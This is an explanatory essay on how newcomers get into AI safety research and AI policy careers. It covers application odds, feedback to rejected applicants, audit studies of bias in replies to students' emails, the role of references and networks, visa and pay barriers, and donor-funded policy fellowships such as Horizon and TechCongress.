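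In Pivotal's example of a student, *p* is 2%, *F* is £7,500, *I* is £8,000 and *A* is £3,000. Spending four hours on the application at £20 an hour costs £80, which leaves an expected gain of £180. If the application took 22 hours, the student would expect to lose £180. A professional in another example has a 10% chance, would give up a salary of £16,000 and would gain £10,000 of other benefits. At £60 an hour, the professional would expect to lose £20 by spending three hours on the application, but gain £40 by spending two.

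These answers depend heavily on *I*, which applicants can set almost as high as they like. Applicants are also bad at estimating *p*. Pivotal suggests that they compare themselves with past fellows, but *Capacity constraints make admissions processes less predictable* explains that this can mislead because an applicant's chances depend on who else applies when places are limited. One discouraged applicant objected that a few exceptional people probably have good odds while most have almost none. They added that the time could go into another application with better odds, and that repeated rejection is demoralising.

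The calculator also leaves out the effect on other applicants. Someone who wins a place usually takes it from somebody else, so applying may be worthwhile for the applicant but a waste of time overall, particularly if reviewers cannot reliably judge which candidate is better.

### Rejection letters and shared applications

Applicants who narrowly miss a place can't tell from a standard rejection letter how close they came. In 2026, an applicant with several rejections collected letters from about 20 organisations and used Claude to compare them. Almost all the letters advised people to apply again, and nearly half recommended BlueDot Impact courses, which many applicants to advanced fellowships have already taken.

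Some organisations treat rejected applicants better. ML4Good has seven versions of its rejection letter, including ones for people who are too young, overqualified or better suited to another track. It invites the overqualified to teach. One MATS applicant who reached the final stage received long comments on their work test, and a language model had written much of the feedback. The Horizon Accelerator, a policy programme, invites its best rejected applicants to a workshop in Washington and pays their expenses.

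The collector of the letters would like more organisations to distinguish between near misses, people who need more training, people who applied to the wrong track and people with little chance. This would help, but it relies on the same uncertain assessments as the original decision, and wrongly telling someone they have little chance could do lasting harm. MATS says it routinely accepts people who have applied many times before. In its summer 2026 round, returning applicants did better than first-time ones, mainly because more of them passed the early stages. They may have improved, or stronger applicants may have been more likely to reapply.

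Detailed feedback takes time and can expose an organisation to legal complaints, so the collector also proposes that programmes share applications. People could fill in one profile for several fellowships, and a programme could refer applicants it narrowly rejected directly to another. MATS and Astra already let applicants reuse references and coding scores. Programmes would need applicants' permission to share more, and some may not trust one another's judgement.

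If programmes shared a single test, applicants would save time, but every programme would make the same mistakes. Suppose 2,000 people apply to two programmes with 100 places each, and each programme's assessment correlates at 0.5 with later performance. If both programmes use the same score and fill their 200 places with the top scorers, they admit about 39 of the best 100 applicants. If they assess people separately and make independent mistakes, they admit about 42, even before filling the places left empty by people with two offers. If they then select on the average of their two scores, they admit about 51. On these assumptions, programmes would gain more from exchanging scores than from adopting a common test, but applicants would still have to take both tests.

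## Who gets a reply, a reference or an introduction

An applicant who loses a place through a random mistake may have better luck with another programme, but someone whom senior people overlook because of a name, a nationality or a lack of connections may meet the same obstacle every time. Informal access leaves more room for such bias than a scored application does, because nobody records who wrote, who got an answer and why.

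### Identical emails from invented students

In an experiment reported in *What Happens Before?* (2015), Milkman, Akinola and Chugh emailed 6,548 professors at 259 American universities in spring 2010. Each professor got one message from an invented student who planned to apply for a doctorate and asked for ten minutes to discuss the professor's work and possible ways to get involved in it.

The researchers varied only the student's name and whether the student would be on campus that day or the following Monday, choosing both at random. They had checked that readers associated each of the 20 names with a man or a woman and with one of five groups (white, Black, Hispanic, Indian or Chinese).

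Professors replied to 67% of the emails. The table compares white men with everyone else.

| Requested meeting | Replies to white men | Replies to others | Meetings agreed with white men | Meetings agreed with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 69% | 67% | 36% | 37% |
| Next Monday | 74% | 64% | 48% | 38% |

Chance could easily explain the small differences in the first row, but not the ten-point gaps in the second. The researchers think that when a student asks to meet today, professors check whether they have ten minutes free. When the request is for next week, they ask whether the student is worth meeting, and stereotypes can influence the answer. The replies fit this explanation, since professors asked for more credentials when the meeting was a week away. If this explanation is right, AI safety newcomers have reason to worry, because most of what they want from a mentor is more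 than a week away.

The whole gap came from unanswered emails. Professors who replied were equally encouraging to every group, so students who were ignored would have had no refusal to question. The adjusted gap for next-week requests was largest for Indian men and Chinese women, at about 17 percentage points, compared with 9 for Hispanic men, 8 for Black men and 5 for white women.

Gaps also differed by discipline. For next-week requests, Milkman and colleagues estimate a gap of 25 points in business, 19 in education, 11 in engineering and computer science, 8 in the social sciences, and 8 in the natural sciences and mathematics. In the fine arts, the reply rate for white men was about 7 points lower than for others. The estimate for engineering and computer science, the category closest to technical AI safety, has a margin of error of about 8 points.

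Better-paid disciplines tended to have larger gaps. Milkman, Akinola and Chugh's earlier working paper on the same data, *Heterogeneity in Discrimination?*, found that the gap grew by four percentage points for every additional $13,265 in average salary. Professors at private universities, which pay more, replied to 77% of white men and 66% of others. At public universities the figures were 68% and 64%, a difference that could be due to chance. The pattern may not extend to AI companies, which pay more still, because disciplines differ in much besides pay and the highest average salary in the data was about $119,000.

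The gap in reply rates was no smaller in disciplines or universities with more women and minorities. Only Chinese students clearly did better by writing to a professor of their own group, which raised their reply rate by about 9 percentage points. Assistant professors replied slightly more often than full professors, which supports Nanda's advice to write to less senior people.

### The same test in Australia

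Goldsmith, MacKenzie and Wynter (2024), in *Racial Bias in Academia*, report a similar experiment from June 2017. They emailed 7,240 academics at eight Australian research universities, all senior enough to supervise doctoral students. The ten names suggested a man and a woman from each of five groups: white, Indigenous Australian, South Asian, Chinese and Arab.

An American professor might have taken an Indian or Chinese name as a sign of weak English or an unfamiliar degree. The Australian researchers tried to prevent this by writing the email in fluent English, sending it from a University of Sydney address and saying that the student had recently finished an honours degree.

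They had planned to wait a week before telling recipients about the experiment, but stopped after 24 hours because staff at one university noticed several identical emails. They then received nearly 500 queries, many of them complaints, and some callers threatened MacKenzie with consequences for her career. After 312 academics withdrew their data, 6,928 emails remained. Recipients had answered 43.1% of the emails, and 35.6% of the emails had received a positive answer, meaning an agreement to meet or a request for more information.

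Emails with white names got a reply 7 percentage points more often than the others, and a positive reply 9 points more often. So the Australians, unlike the American professors, also treated students differently in what they wrote back. Emails with women's names got a reply 3 points more often than those with men's names, and a positive reply 2 points more often. In engineering and computing, 42% of emails with white names got a positive reply, compared with 33% of the rest. More junior academics showed less bias.

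Goldsmith and colleagues argue that suspicion of spam cannot explain the gap, because they assigned names at random. Random assignment made suspicious people equally likely to receive each name, but those people may still have found some names more suspicious than others. Some of the gap may therefore reflect fear of fraud, though a real student with the same name would still go without a reply. The researchers also used only one man's and one woman's name for each group, so recipients may have reacted to something else about a name, such as the social class it suggested.

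### From professors to AI safety researchers

Neither experiment tested AI safety researchers. The invented students also offered no evidence of ability, which Nanda and Jemima advise newcomers to include. A recipient who can look at a good replication may pay less attention to the sender's name. But someone with more email than they can answer has to judge quickly, and stereotypes can easily influence quick judgements. The experiments are a good reason to expect some gap in AI safety, but they can't show how large it is.

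A modest gap could matter a lot if it recurred. Suppose that members of one group are *r* times as likely as others to succeed at each of *k* steps. Their relative chance of getting through all of them is

*r*ᵏ.

For next-week requests in the American experiment, *r* was 64 ÷ 74, or about 0.86. If the same disadvantage applied separately to getting a reply, a call, an introduction and a reference, members of the disadvantaged group would be only about 56% as likely as others to get the reference. But the American professors treated everyone alike once they had replied, so the gap may not recur at every step. If it affects only the first email, members of the group could get as many replies as others by sending about 16% more emails.

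They would first have to know it was worth writing again. Many people take silence as a judgement of their ability and may never apply. Those who do apply will have missed advice that others received. Milkman told Knowledge at Wharton that insiders in many industries know things that outsiders don't, and that applicants who get encouragement and mentoring therefore have a huge advantage.

### References from inside the field

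Newcomers who know someone in AI safety can use that person's reference in a formal application. *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, one of the unsigned analyses of MATS admissions, covers everyone who applied for summer 2026. Applicants could name two referees, and an AI model sorted the referees by the kind of place they worked.

Mentors ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2% of the rest. This was the largest difference for any kind of referee. For referees who were academics in AI or machine learning, the figures were 11.3% and 7.1%. Mentors ranked applicants with a referee from an industry unrelated to AI less often than applicants without such a referee (4.4% compared with 9.2%).

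The comparison exaggerates the advantage somewhat, because the 7.2% includes 412 people with no recorded referee, many of whom had dropped out or failed before completing a full application. Without them, the figure rises to 8.9%. About three-quarters of the people mentors ranked (140 of 189) had no referee at an AI safety organisation, so outsiders can get in without one. Among empirical applicants who reached the mentors, having such a referee only weakly predicted being ranked (AUC 0.57, where 0.5 is chance).

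*Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* examines mentors' ratings of 86 fellows from the ninth cohort after their admission. The average rating was 7.65 for the 32 fellows with a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.31 for the others. Scores from MATS's central reviewers, available for 59 of the fellows, explained 18.3% of the variation in mentors' ratings, and adding the type of referee did not improve the prediction.

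One explanation for these results is that people at AI safety organisations are good judges of newcomers, because they have seen many beginners attempt similar research. The employers Teichman interviewed trusted references from such people for that reason. Fellows with these referees did get slightly higher ratings, as one would expect if the referees had recognised talent.

The other explanation is that referees vouch for people who are already in the field. Mentors rated fellows partly on their knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. Someone who has spent time at an AI safety organisation should do well on both, even if they are no better at research. MATS's analysis calls having such a referee the easiest possible way to tell whether a person is "in the field", and recommends showing mentors this information more prominently when they choose fellows. If MATS did so and mentors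 gave it more weight, people with connections would have a larger advantage.

The ratings slightly favour the second explanation. Referees with special insight should have told mentors something the central reviewers had missed, and there is no sign that they did. But 59 fellows are too few to rule out a modest benefit, and the analysis recorded only where referees worked, not how enthusiastic their letters were, which is where a good referee's judgement would show.

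Other results from the same admissions round make it unlikely that mentors were simply admitting insiders. According to the overview of the MATS analysis, a question asking applicants to tick their past involvement in AI safety was probably not very useful. Mentors seem to care more about having seen someone work. In one group of extra applicants whom MATS passed on to mentors, nine of the 15 who had come only through Nanda's training were ranked, compared with 13 of the other 118. The two groups are not strictly comparable because Nanda ran his own selection process, but he had also watched his trainees work for weeks.

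A reference can be accurate and still unfair. Six months in a good research group may show that someone is able, and the referee may describe that time honestly. But an equally able person whose email to the group went unanswered has no comparable experience for a referee to describe.

### Hiring through people one knows

Personal connections seem to matter even more for jobs in operations, programme management and research management. In 2026, a group investigating how people enter these jobs contacted about 20 AI safety organisations, and 12 replied. Its first findings draw on seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and one written reply.

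Four participants said that personal connection was the most common way of hiring, and all but one of the rest implied it. Organisations approached people they already knew, took a departing colleague's recommendation or hired someone they had met at a conference. When they advertised openly, several got few applicants, or mostly applicants who knew little about the field. AI tools had also made it so easy to apply that written applications no longer showed who was interested or could think clearly.

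Some participants put a candidate's commitment to the mission first, arguing that a new employee can learn the rest. Others put professional skill first, arguing that anyone who accepts the field's salaries is probably committed already. A manager who has spent a whole career in AI safety may also struggle to judge experience in government or consulting, or mistake ignorance of the field's vocabulary for a lack of commitment. An outsider's chances could therefore vary between organisations.

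This caution can harm employers. One participant described operations staff with no background in operations, whose decisions others had to correct. Another had seen researchers become managers out of duty rather than because the work suited them. By contrast, one organisation hired a senior professional with no experience of AI safety, who learned enough within weeks and made the organisation much more effective.

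This evidence is thin, because most participants worked in field-building or governance rather than technical research, and the investigators had themselves spent months observing how hard it was to get such jobs. One small research organisation said that operations hiring was not among its main problems, because it had filled its last vacancy through a referral. Employers may therefore not notice a barrier, since an organisation that hires well through its network has no reason to look outside it.

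Not all organisations struggle to attract applicants. Kidd says that MATS gets so many applications for its operations jobs that it hires only about 2% of applicants. Large, well-known programmes probably get more applications than small ones, which would explain the difference. Kidd thinks that many jobs in finance, law, marketing and personnel don't require deep commitment to the mission, but he expects employers to be choosier when a job depends on specialist knowledge or connections. That is reasonable for jobs that involve raising money or recruiting mentors, but it also means that these jobs go to people who already have contacts.

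Work tests partly solve this problem, because a stranger can complete a budget or plan an event as well as a friend can. For operations jobs, participants relied on these tests more than on anything else, whatever they thought about commitment. The investigators were less sure that the tests measured the skills the jobs needed. Strangers also still have to hear about the vacancy.

### Researchers with unfamiliar methods

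A newcomer may know plenty of people and still lack a mentor who values their kind of research. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. They asked about research with human participants, such as interviews, surveys and experiments on whether people become emotionally dependent on chatbots.

Respondents from all backgrounds agreed that the field needed more evidence about AI's effects on people. Several technical researchers criticised their colleagues for reducing complicated harms to a single score. But technical researchers tended to value human research less than others did and collaborated less across disciplines. Many participants reported tension with their mentors, institutions or sectors over human research.

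A psychologist who wants to enter AI safety may therefore have trouble finding a supervisor, and a technical fellow who proposes interviews may face pressure to run a benchmark instead. This would follow from Ahmed and colleagues' account of how a community passes on its assumptions. MATS also gives lower scores for distantly related research experience, which could have a similar effect.

But a mentor may advise against a human study for practical reasons rather than out of prejudice. Participants named a lack of time, money and access to people as the main obstacles. A fellow with ten weeks may be unable to get ethical approval, recruit participants and analyse the results. Bo and colleagues also warn that the people who volunteered for interviews were probably already interested in human research. Their findings show that the tension exists, but are a poor guide to how many newcomers it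 keeps out.

### Place, visas, money and language

Only about eight of the 93 people in that survey were outside North America and Europe. Of the 17 interviewees, 11 worked in North America, five in Europe and one in Asia. Bo and colleagues found most of them through a single conference, so these figures don't show where people in the field as a whole are based. They do fit with the locations of the best-known fellowships, most of which take place in Berkeley or London.

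Distance matters most for informal access. Someone in Nairobi can fill in the same application form as someone in Berkeley, but can't sit next to a senior researcher at lunch or hear about a job before anyone advertises it. Going to a conference makes up for some of this, but means paying for a flight.

Needing a visa can disadvantage a fellow even after the programme ends. Once offered a place, the fellow has to get a visa that allows the fellowship before the programme starts. If the right to stay ends with the fellowship, the fellow must leave just when new contacts might lead to work. An employer then has to decide whether a junior candidate is worth the cost and delay of another visa, when a local fellow can start at once.

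Stipends help only once a fellowship begins. Before that, a newcomer needs free time for applications and independent projects, and perhaps savings to cover a gap between jobs. Fewer than a third of the alumni in MATS's 2024 survey said they would have come without a stipend, so pay probably affects who can take part. The stipend cut that let MATS admit more people may have kept out others who could no longer afford to come, and they would not appear in a survey of alumni.

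Language affects both applications and emails. The written answers and timed reasoning test at MATS give fluent readers and writers an advantage that may have little to do with research. In the summer 2026 round, according to the overview of the MATS analysis, applicants whose text a detector flagged as AI-written did worse, although the programme's policy on AI use was not explicit enough. People writing in a second language have more reason than others to ask a model to tidy their prose. The analysis recommended a clearer policy. MATS now bans AI-written text, which is fairer than a hidden penalty but takes away a tool that could have made up for weaker English. Good English does not remove every barrier, as the Australian experiment shows.

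### Help that does not depend on knowing someone

Remote programmes remove several of these barriers. A SPAR participant needs no visa and can keep a job or stay at university, and OpenAI lets its fellows work remotely. But SPAR's 2025 terms included no pay, so it suits people who can afford to work for nothing. Remote fellows also miss the unplanned conversations that Astra and LASR Labs fellows get by working among other researchers. They depend more on their mentors for introductions, and some SPAR mentors are too new to know many people.

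Some programmes pay to bring people to places where they can make contacts. The Horizon Accelerator does this with a workshop for rejected applicants, held over a few days in Washington. The workshop cannot replace a fellowship, but participants can meet someone who could later answer an email or write a reference.

CeMENT, a mentoring workshop for women economists, produced lasting gains for participants, which suggests that even brief mentoring can matter. The workshop gave them advice and contacts that other economists often pick up informally. The mentors had already agreed to come, so participants did not have to persuade a busy stranger to meet them.

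## Entry into AI policy through placements and personal contacts

People who want to work on AI policy in government need the trust of officials as well as researchers. A researcher may agree to supervise a newcomer because of a strong paper, but a senator's office also needs staff who can explain the subject to non-experts and work with people who disagree.

In late 2025, employers told MATS that the biggest gap among candidates for governance jobs was direct government experience combined with policy knowledge. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. Newcomers can look up these facts, but they need practice to develop a sense of political timing and build good relationships across party lines.

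Victoria Houed, a technologist, applied in 2019 to TechCongress, a non-profit that pays technologists to spend a year in congressional offices, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). She hoped to work on consumer protection and ended up in the office of the Speaker of the House. The news had given her the impression that the loudest people on social media held the power. Working in Congress, she found that members' influence depended more on their seniority, committees and leadership positions than on the quality of their ideas. A newcomer who doesn't know this could spend months persuading a member who has too little influence to advance a bill.

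Experience inside government may be less useful for learning which policies work. A grantmaker consulted for a 2026 review of hiring in AI safety argued that political advocates get weak and slow feedback, and often disagree strongly about which of their actions helped. The grantmaker had entered the field early in their career, so they had some reason to play down such experience. Still, someone can learn how to get a clause into a bill without finding out whether the clause improved safety.

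Technical people can struggle to get policy experience. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Remco Zwetsloot recalls that when he helped hire staff for the research centre CSET in 2019, technical candidates who had never worked in policy were a risky choice. It was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He tried to advise the technical candidates but had few programmes to send them to. He later co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains such people and helps them find places in federal agencies, Congress and think tanks.

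### From application to placement

Horizon fellows start work almost a year after they apply. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes the steps for the 2027 cohort. Applicants had until 30 August 2026 to choose a track (executive branch, Congress or think tank) and answer written questions. Horizon then interviews candidates, checks references and sets a short paid work test. It looks for knowledge of a technology, which may be self-taught, and does not require policy experience. It plans to make most offers by the end of November.

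From January to March, fellows train part-time and online, so they can keep their jobs. They learn how the federal government works and practise writing memos, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting dozens of technology experts from across the policy world.

In April and May, fellows decide which offices to approach. Horizon introduces the fellows to those offices, comments on their applications and prepares them for interviews. The offices decide whether to make an offer. Most fellows get several offers, and nearly all find a place. These introductions give newcomers help that other people get from well-connected friends.

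Fellows of IEEE-USA, a professional body for engineers, do more of this work themselves. They visit congressional offices that interest them and offer their services. IEEE-USA's *General Information* compares this to looking for a job. The main difference is that a fellow costs the office nothing, so the office risks less by taking on someone it doesn't know.

Most Horizon fellows start in the summer. Horizon pays them, and the host office supervises and directs their work. The table gives the terms for each level.

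| Level | Typical experience | First term | Base salary | Possible hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years, no PhD | 6 months | $78,000 | Think tanks |
| Fellow | 3 years or more, or a PhD | 12 months | $130,000 | Government or think tanks |
| Senior fellow | 12 years or more, with leadership | 12 months | $190,000 or more | Government or think tanks |

Fellows also receive $17,000 in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington. A year's placement at the middle level therefore costs Horizon up to $153,000, excluding staff and training. That is nearly four times what MATS expected to pay for each additional fellow in 2026. But MATS fellows stay for only 10 to 12 weeks, so Horizon's cost per month is slightly lower.

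Pay can also affect who applies. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that he didn't want the salary to be a reason to turn the fellowship down, but also didn't want to attract people who would refuse a government salary afterwards. At the time, most fellows had a base salary of $105,000. The equivalent salary is now 24% higher.

TechCongress places people only in Congress. Travis Moore founded it after struggling, while working for a House member, to find experts who could answer complicated questions about technology. It is now in its 11th year and has placed 140 people. *Fellowship Recruitment and Selections* (TechCongress, 2025) lists 14 fellows for 2025 and a target of 20 for 2026. Sixteen arrived in January 2026 and began with three weeks of orientation (TechCongress, 2026).

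Even if all 16 fellows worked for different members of Congress, they would reach only about 3% of the 535. But a few fellows in the right offices can still do important work. TechCongress' *Our impact* lists examples that include helping to organise the Senate hearing with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and managing an investigation into a Facebook whistleblower's allegations.

People who missed the deadline for TechCongress's January 2027 fellowship can next apply in summer 2027, for a start in January 2028, according to TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*. Horizon's Accelerator suits some people who can't commit to a full-time placement. It is for people such as mid-career professionals who need money and contacts while changing careers, and academics who want to do policy projects alongside their research, according to La Follette School of Public Affairs' *Apply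 by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026).

### Citizenship, clearance and living in Washington

Citizenship or immigration status can rule people out of these posts, however able they are. TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship* restricts applications to US citizens and people eligible for DACA, a programme that protects from deportation some immigrants who arrived as children.

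Nationality and security clearance can limit access to government placements, as in one US marine policy fellowship. NOAA Sea Grant's *Knauss 2026 Fellowship Key Talking Points for Applicants* (2024) warns that dual citizens and permanent residents may have up to 30% fewer positions to choose from. Most positions require a public trust clearance, which involves a background check, and some require a secret clearance. Fellows must answer detailed questions about their personal history, and conduct that was legal in their state may still count against them under federal law. AI posts in defence or intelligence could well be more restrictive.

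Location narrows the choice further. People who work on American policy usually have to spend a lot of time in Washington, and those who work on European Union policy will probably need to live in Brussels. A researcher in India can join SPAR from home but can't become a TechCongress fellow. They may do better at a think tank, or in the Indian government, where their nationality would be an advantage. Some government posts also require a law or policy degree.

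### Research fellowships and training for insiders

GovAI's research fellows choose their own projects and don't need a government office to take them. *Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025) reports that some fellows extended their earlier work, while others tried entirely new subjects. The fellowship suits people who want to develop an idea, or who lack the citizenship required for a government post. Fellows finish with a piece of research and contacts among experts. But a GovAI supervisor can vouch for a fellow's research more easily than for how the fellow would handle a dispute between two Senate offices.

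The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) gives its fellows less freedom to choose their subject but closer contact with a practitioner. According to Rutgers University, its 2026 fellowship paid $15,000 or $22,000 for three months of full-time work with a policy expert on the expert's portfolio. Fellows could work remotely or in Washington.

MATS's study concludes that working inside a real policy process is far more valuable than doing a policy project in isolation. That seems plausible for people who want government jobs. The conclusion is weaker evidence against programmes like GovAI's, because their fellows have supervisors and meet other experts.

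Another approach is to teach people who already work in government about AI. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, runs a fellowship in AI policy for mid-career conservative staff in Congress and the administration. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* reports that FAI also helps run a network for more senior policymakers, with dinners and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Samuel Hammond, who directs FAI's AI policy work, says that congressional staff increasingly come to him because their bosses want to do something about AI but have given them no other direction.

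These staff already know how their institutions work and have colleagues who trust them. Zwetsloot's experience at CSET suggests that teaching them about AI may be easier than teaching technologists about government. But a short course probably won't teach a legislative aide to find a mistake in a company's technical argument that someone who has built AI systems may spot quickly.

### Donors and fellows in government

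Placements cost government little or nothing because donors pay for them. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the report for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. The three senators leading work on AI legislation under Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, each had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal also had one, who had come directly from OpenAI.

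Critics feared that the fellows would direct Congress towards AI's long-term risks and away from more immediate rules for technology companies. Open Philanthropy also had links to those companies, and had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Lazzaro says the arrangement is legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets non-profits pay fellows who work in government, but many of Politico's sources still considered it a conflict of interest.

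In his interview with the Chronicle of Philanthropy the following month, Zwetsloot responded that he had run Horizon's fellowship independently, although Open Philanthropy had incubated it and given almost $3 million for the 2022 class. He said Horizon took no policy positions, let fellows and host offices set their own agenda, and refused money from donors who seemed to want specific policy outcomes from the fellowship. In his experience, people who had worked at large AI companies did not necessarily support them, and some were quite critical.

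He added that Horizon now had to raise money from a wide range of sources. Its other donors included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. But according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. That was more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent organisation. Meta co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife run Good Ventures and also backed Open Philanthropy.

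By 2025, the Examiner had become less worried that fellows would protect AI companies than that they would promote the aims of effective altruists, many of whom support limits on selling advanced chips to China. It found that Horizon's published profiles of two fellows mentioned work on such export controls. It also reported that the office of Senator Jim Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow while drafting letters about Nvidia's relationship with China. In August 2025, Banks introduced a bill to give American customers priority in buying the best chips. His office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape it.

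These cases don't show that the fellows changed any policy. An office that plans to work on chips has good reason to want a fellow who understands them, and many national security conservatives already support export controls. The cases also fit poorly with the charge by Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, that the AI industry is inserting its own staff into Congress, because export controls reduce Nvidia's sales. The controls may, however, help American AI developers compete with Chinese ones.

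Stretton also objects to fellows working on policies in which their funder has an interest. This objection applies even without proof that a fellow changed a law, and even if the funder wants to reduce a danger and has nothing to gain financially.

Horizon's strongest defence is that offices choose their fellows and direct their work, so a donor cannot simply tell a fellow what to write. But the offices choose from people Horizon has selected and trained. A donor who wants government to take AI risks more seriously can also expect some benefit from placing more people who understand AI there, even without asking for a specific law, so Horizon's rule against donors who seek particular outcomes may not exclude them.

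It is also unclear whether fellows share one outlook. By the Examiner's count, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, but this fairly even split is weak evidence of their views on AI. Horizon says it doesn't screen applicants for ideology. A source close to Horizon told the newspaper that fellows held a wide range of views on effective altruism and export controls, and some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. But the source relied on conversations with fellows, and people worried about AI risk may be more likely to apply.

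Company money creates a more direct conflict of interest. In October 2023, the American Association for the Advancement of Science set up a programme that sent six AI specialists to work in Congress, including in Schumer's office. The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers* reports that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia together supplied about 35% of the money. All five companies could gain or lose money from rules the specialists might help to write.

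Congressional rules limit these arrangements in some ways. According to TechCongress' *How to host a fellow*, a Senate office must register a fellow with the Ethics Committee within 30 days and file a form every quarter. Fellows must not replace permanent employees, so TechCongress won't usually give an office a new fellow immediately after the last one leaves. The rules also forbid offices from contributing to a fellow's stipend, so outside funders must pay all of it.

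When congressional staff lack technical knowledge, they get it from company briefings, so without fellows they might rely more heavily on companies. Transformer, which is mainly funded by Coefficient Giving, reports that Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google $16.5 million, while Anthropic and OpenAI spent $6 million between them.

Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, considers privately funded technology fellowships broadly positive, but asks why Congress doesn't hire the experts itself. Congress once had an Office of Technology Assessment, which legislators from both parties oversaw and which produced about 750 reports in 23 years. Congress abolished it in the 1990s, when it cost $22 million a year. Zach Graves of FAI thinks an equivalent would now cost nearly $100 million. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes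 for Congress, has a team of more than 100 people that does some of the same work, though Kosar doesn't think it fully replaces the old office.

Zwetsloot also thinks that government needs its own permanent experts and that fellowships are too small to meet the need. He and Kosar therefore both see fellowships as a stopgap, but only Congress can fund a replacement.

### Where fellows go and what employers want

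Horizon says over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government roles after their fellowship, including at the State Department and the Department of War. Founders Pledge, a charity evaluator, put the share who stayed in policy and public service at 100% in *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile from when the programme was younger. TechCongress says two-thirds of its alumni move into public service and non-profit organisations. The two programmes count different kinds of jobs and start with different people, so the figures do not show that Horizon is more effective than TechCongress.

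Zwetsloot says that Horizon has to select people who are willing to work for public-sector pay in the long run, so many of its fellows might have found such jobs anyway. Some fellows already have policy experience. Lars Erik Schonander was briefing congressional staff on technology for FAI before TechCongress placed him with a Senate committee. He had felt odd recommending policies without having worked on Capitol Hill, and says the year helped him understand the difficulties that members and staff face. Houed's later work on AI policy and strategy at the Commerce Department is better evidence that a placement can redirect a career.

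The Examiner points out that fellows' high rates of later employment in government also strengthen the critics' argument. If an agency hires a fellow after a placement, any influence the donor gained can outlast the donor's funding.

The 2026 review found roughly 15 to 20 fellowships in the AI safety community that prepare people for governance and policy work. Its author's best guess was that a few hundred people finish them each year. There is little public evidence about which candidates policy employers want. The most comprehensive public account dated from 2023, when think tanks, companies and other organisations wanted researchers who could develop a valuable agenda. Newer, unpublished data pointed to demand for experienced political operators and people who combine technical and policy knowledge.

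At least a few of the policy fellowships left places unfilled despite plenty of applications. The review's author suggests that they had trouble finding people who met the basic requirements, though she thinks the field may also be losing capable candidates. If a few hundred people do finish policy fellowships each year, that is a lot compared with the roughly 500 full-time equivalents in non-technical AI safety work in 2025. The 500 figure probably leaves out most of the government offices where Horizon and TechCongress place their fellows, so it can't show whether there are enough jobs for them.
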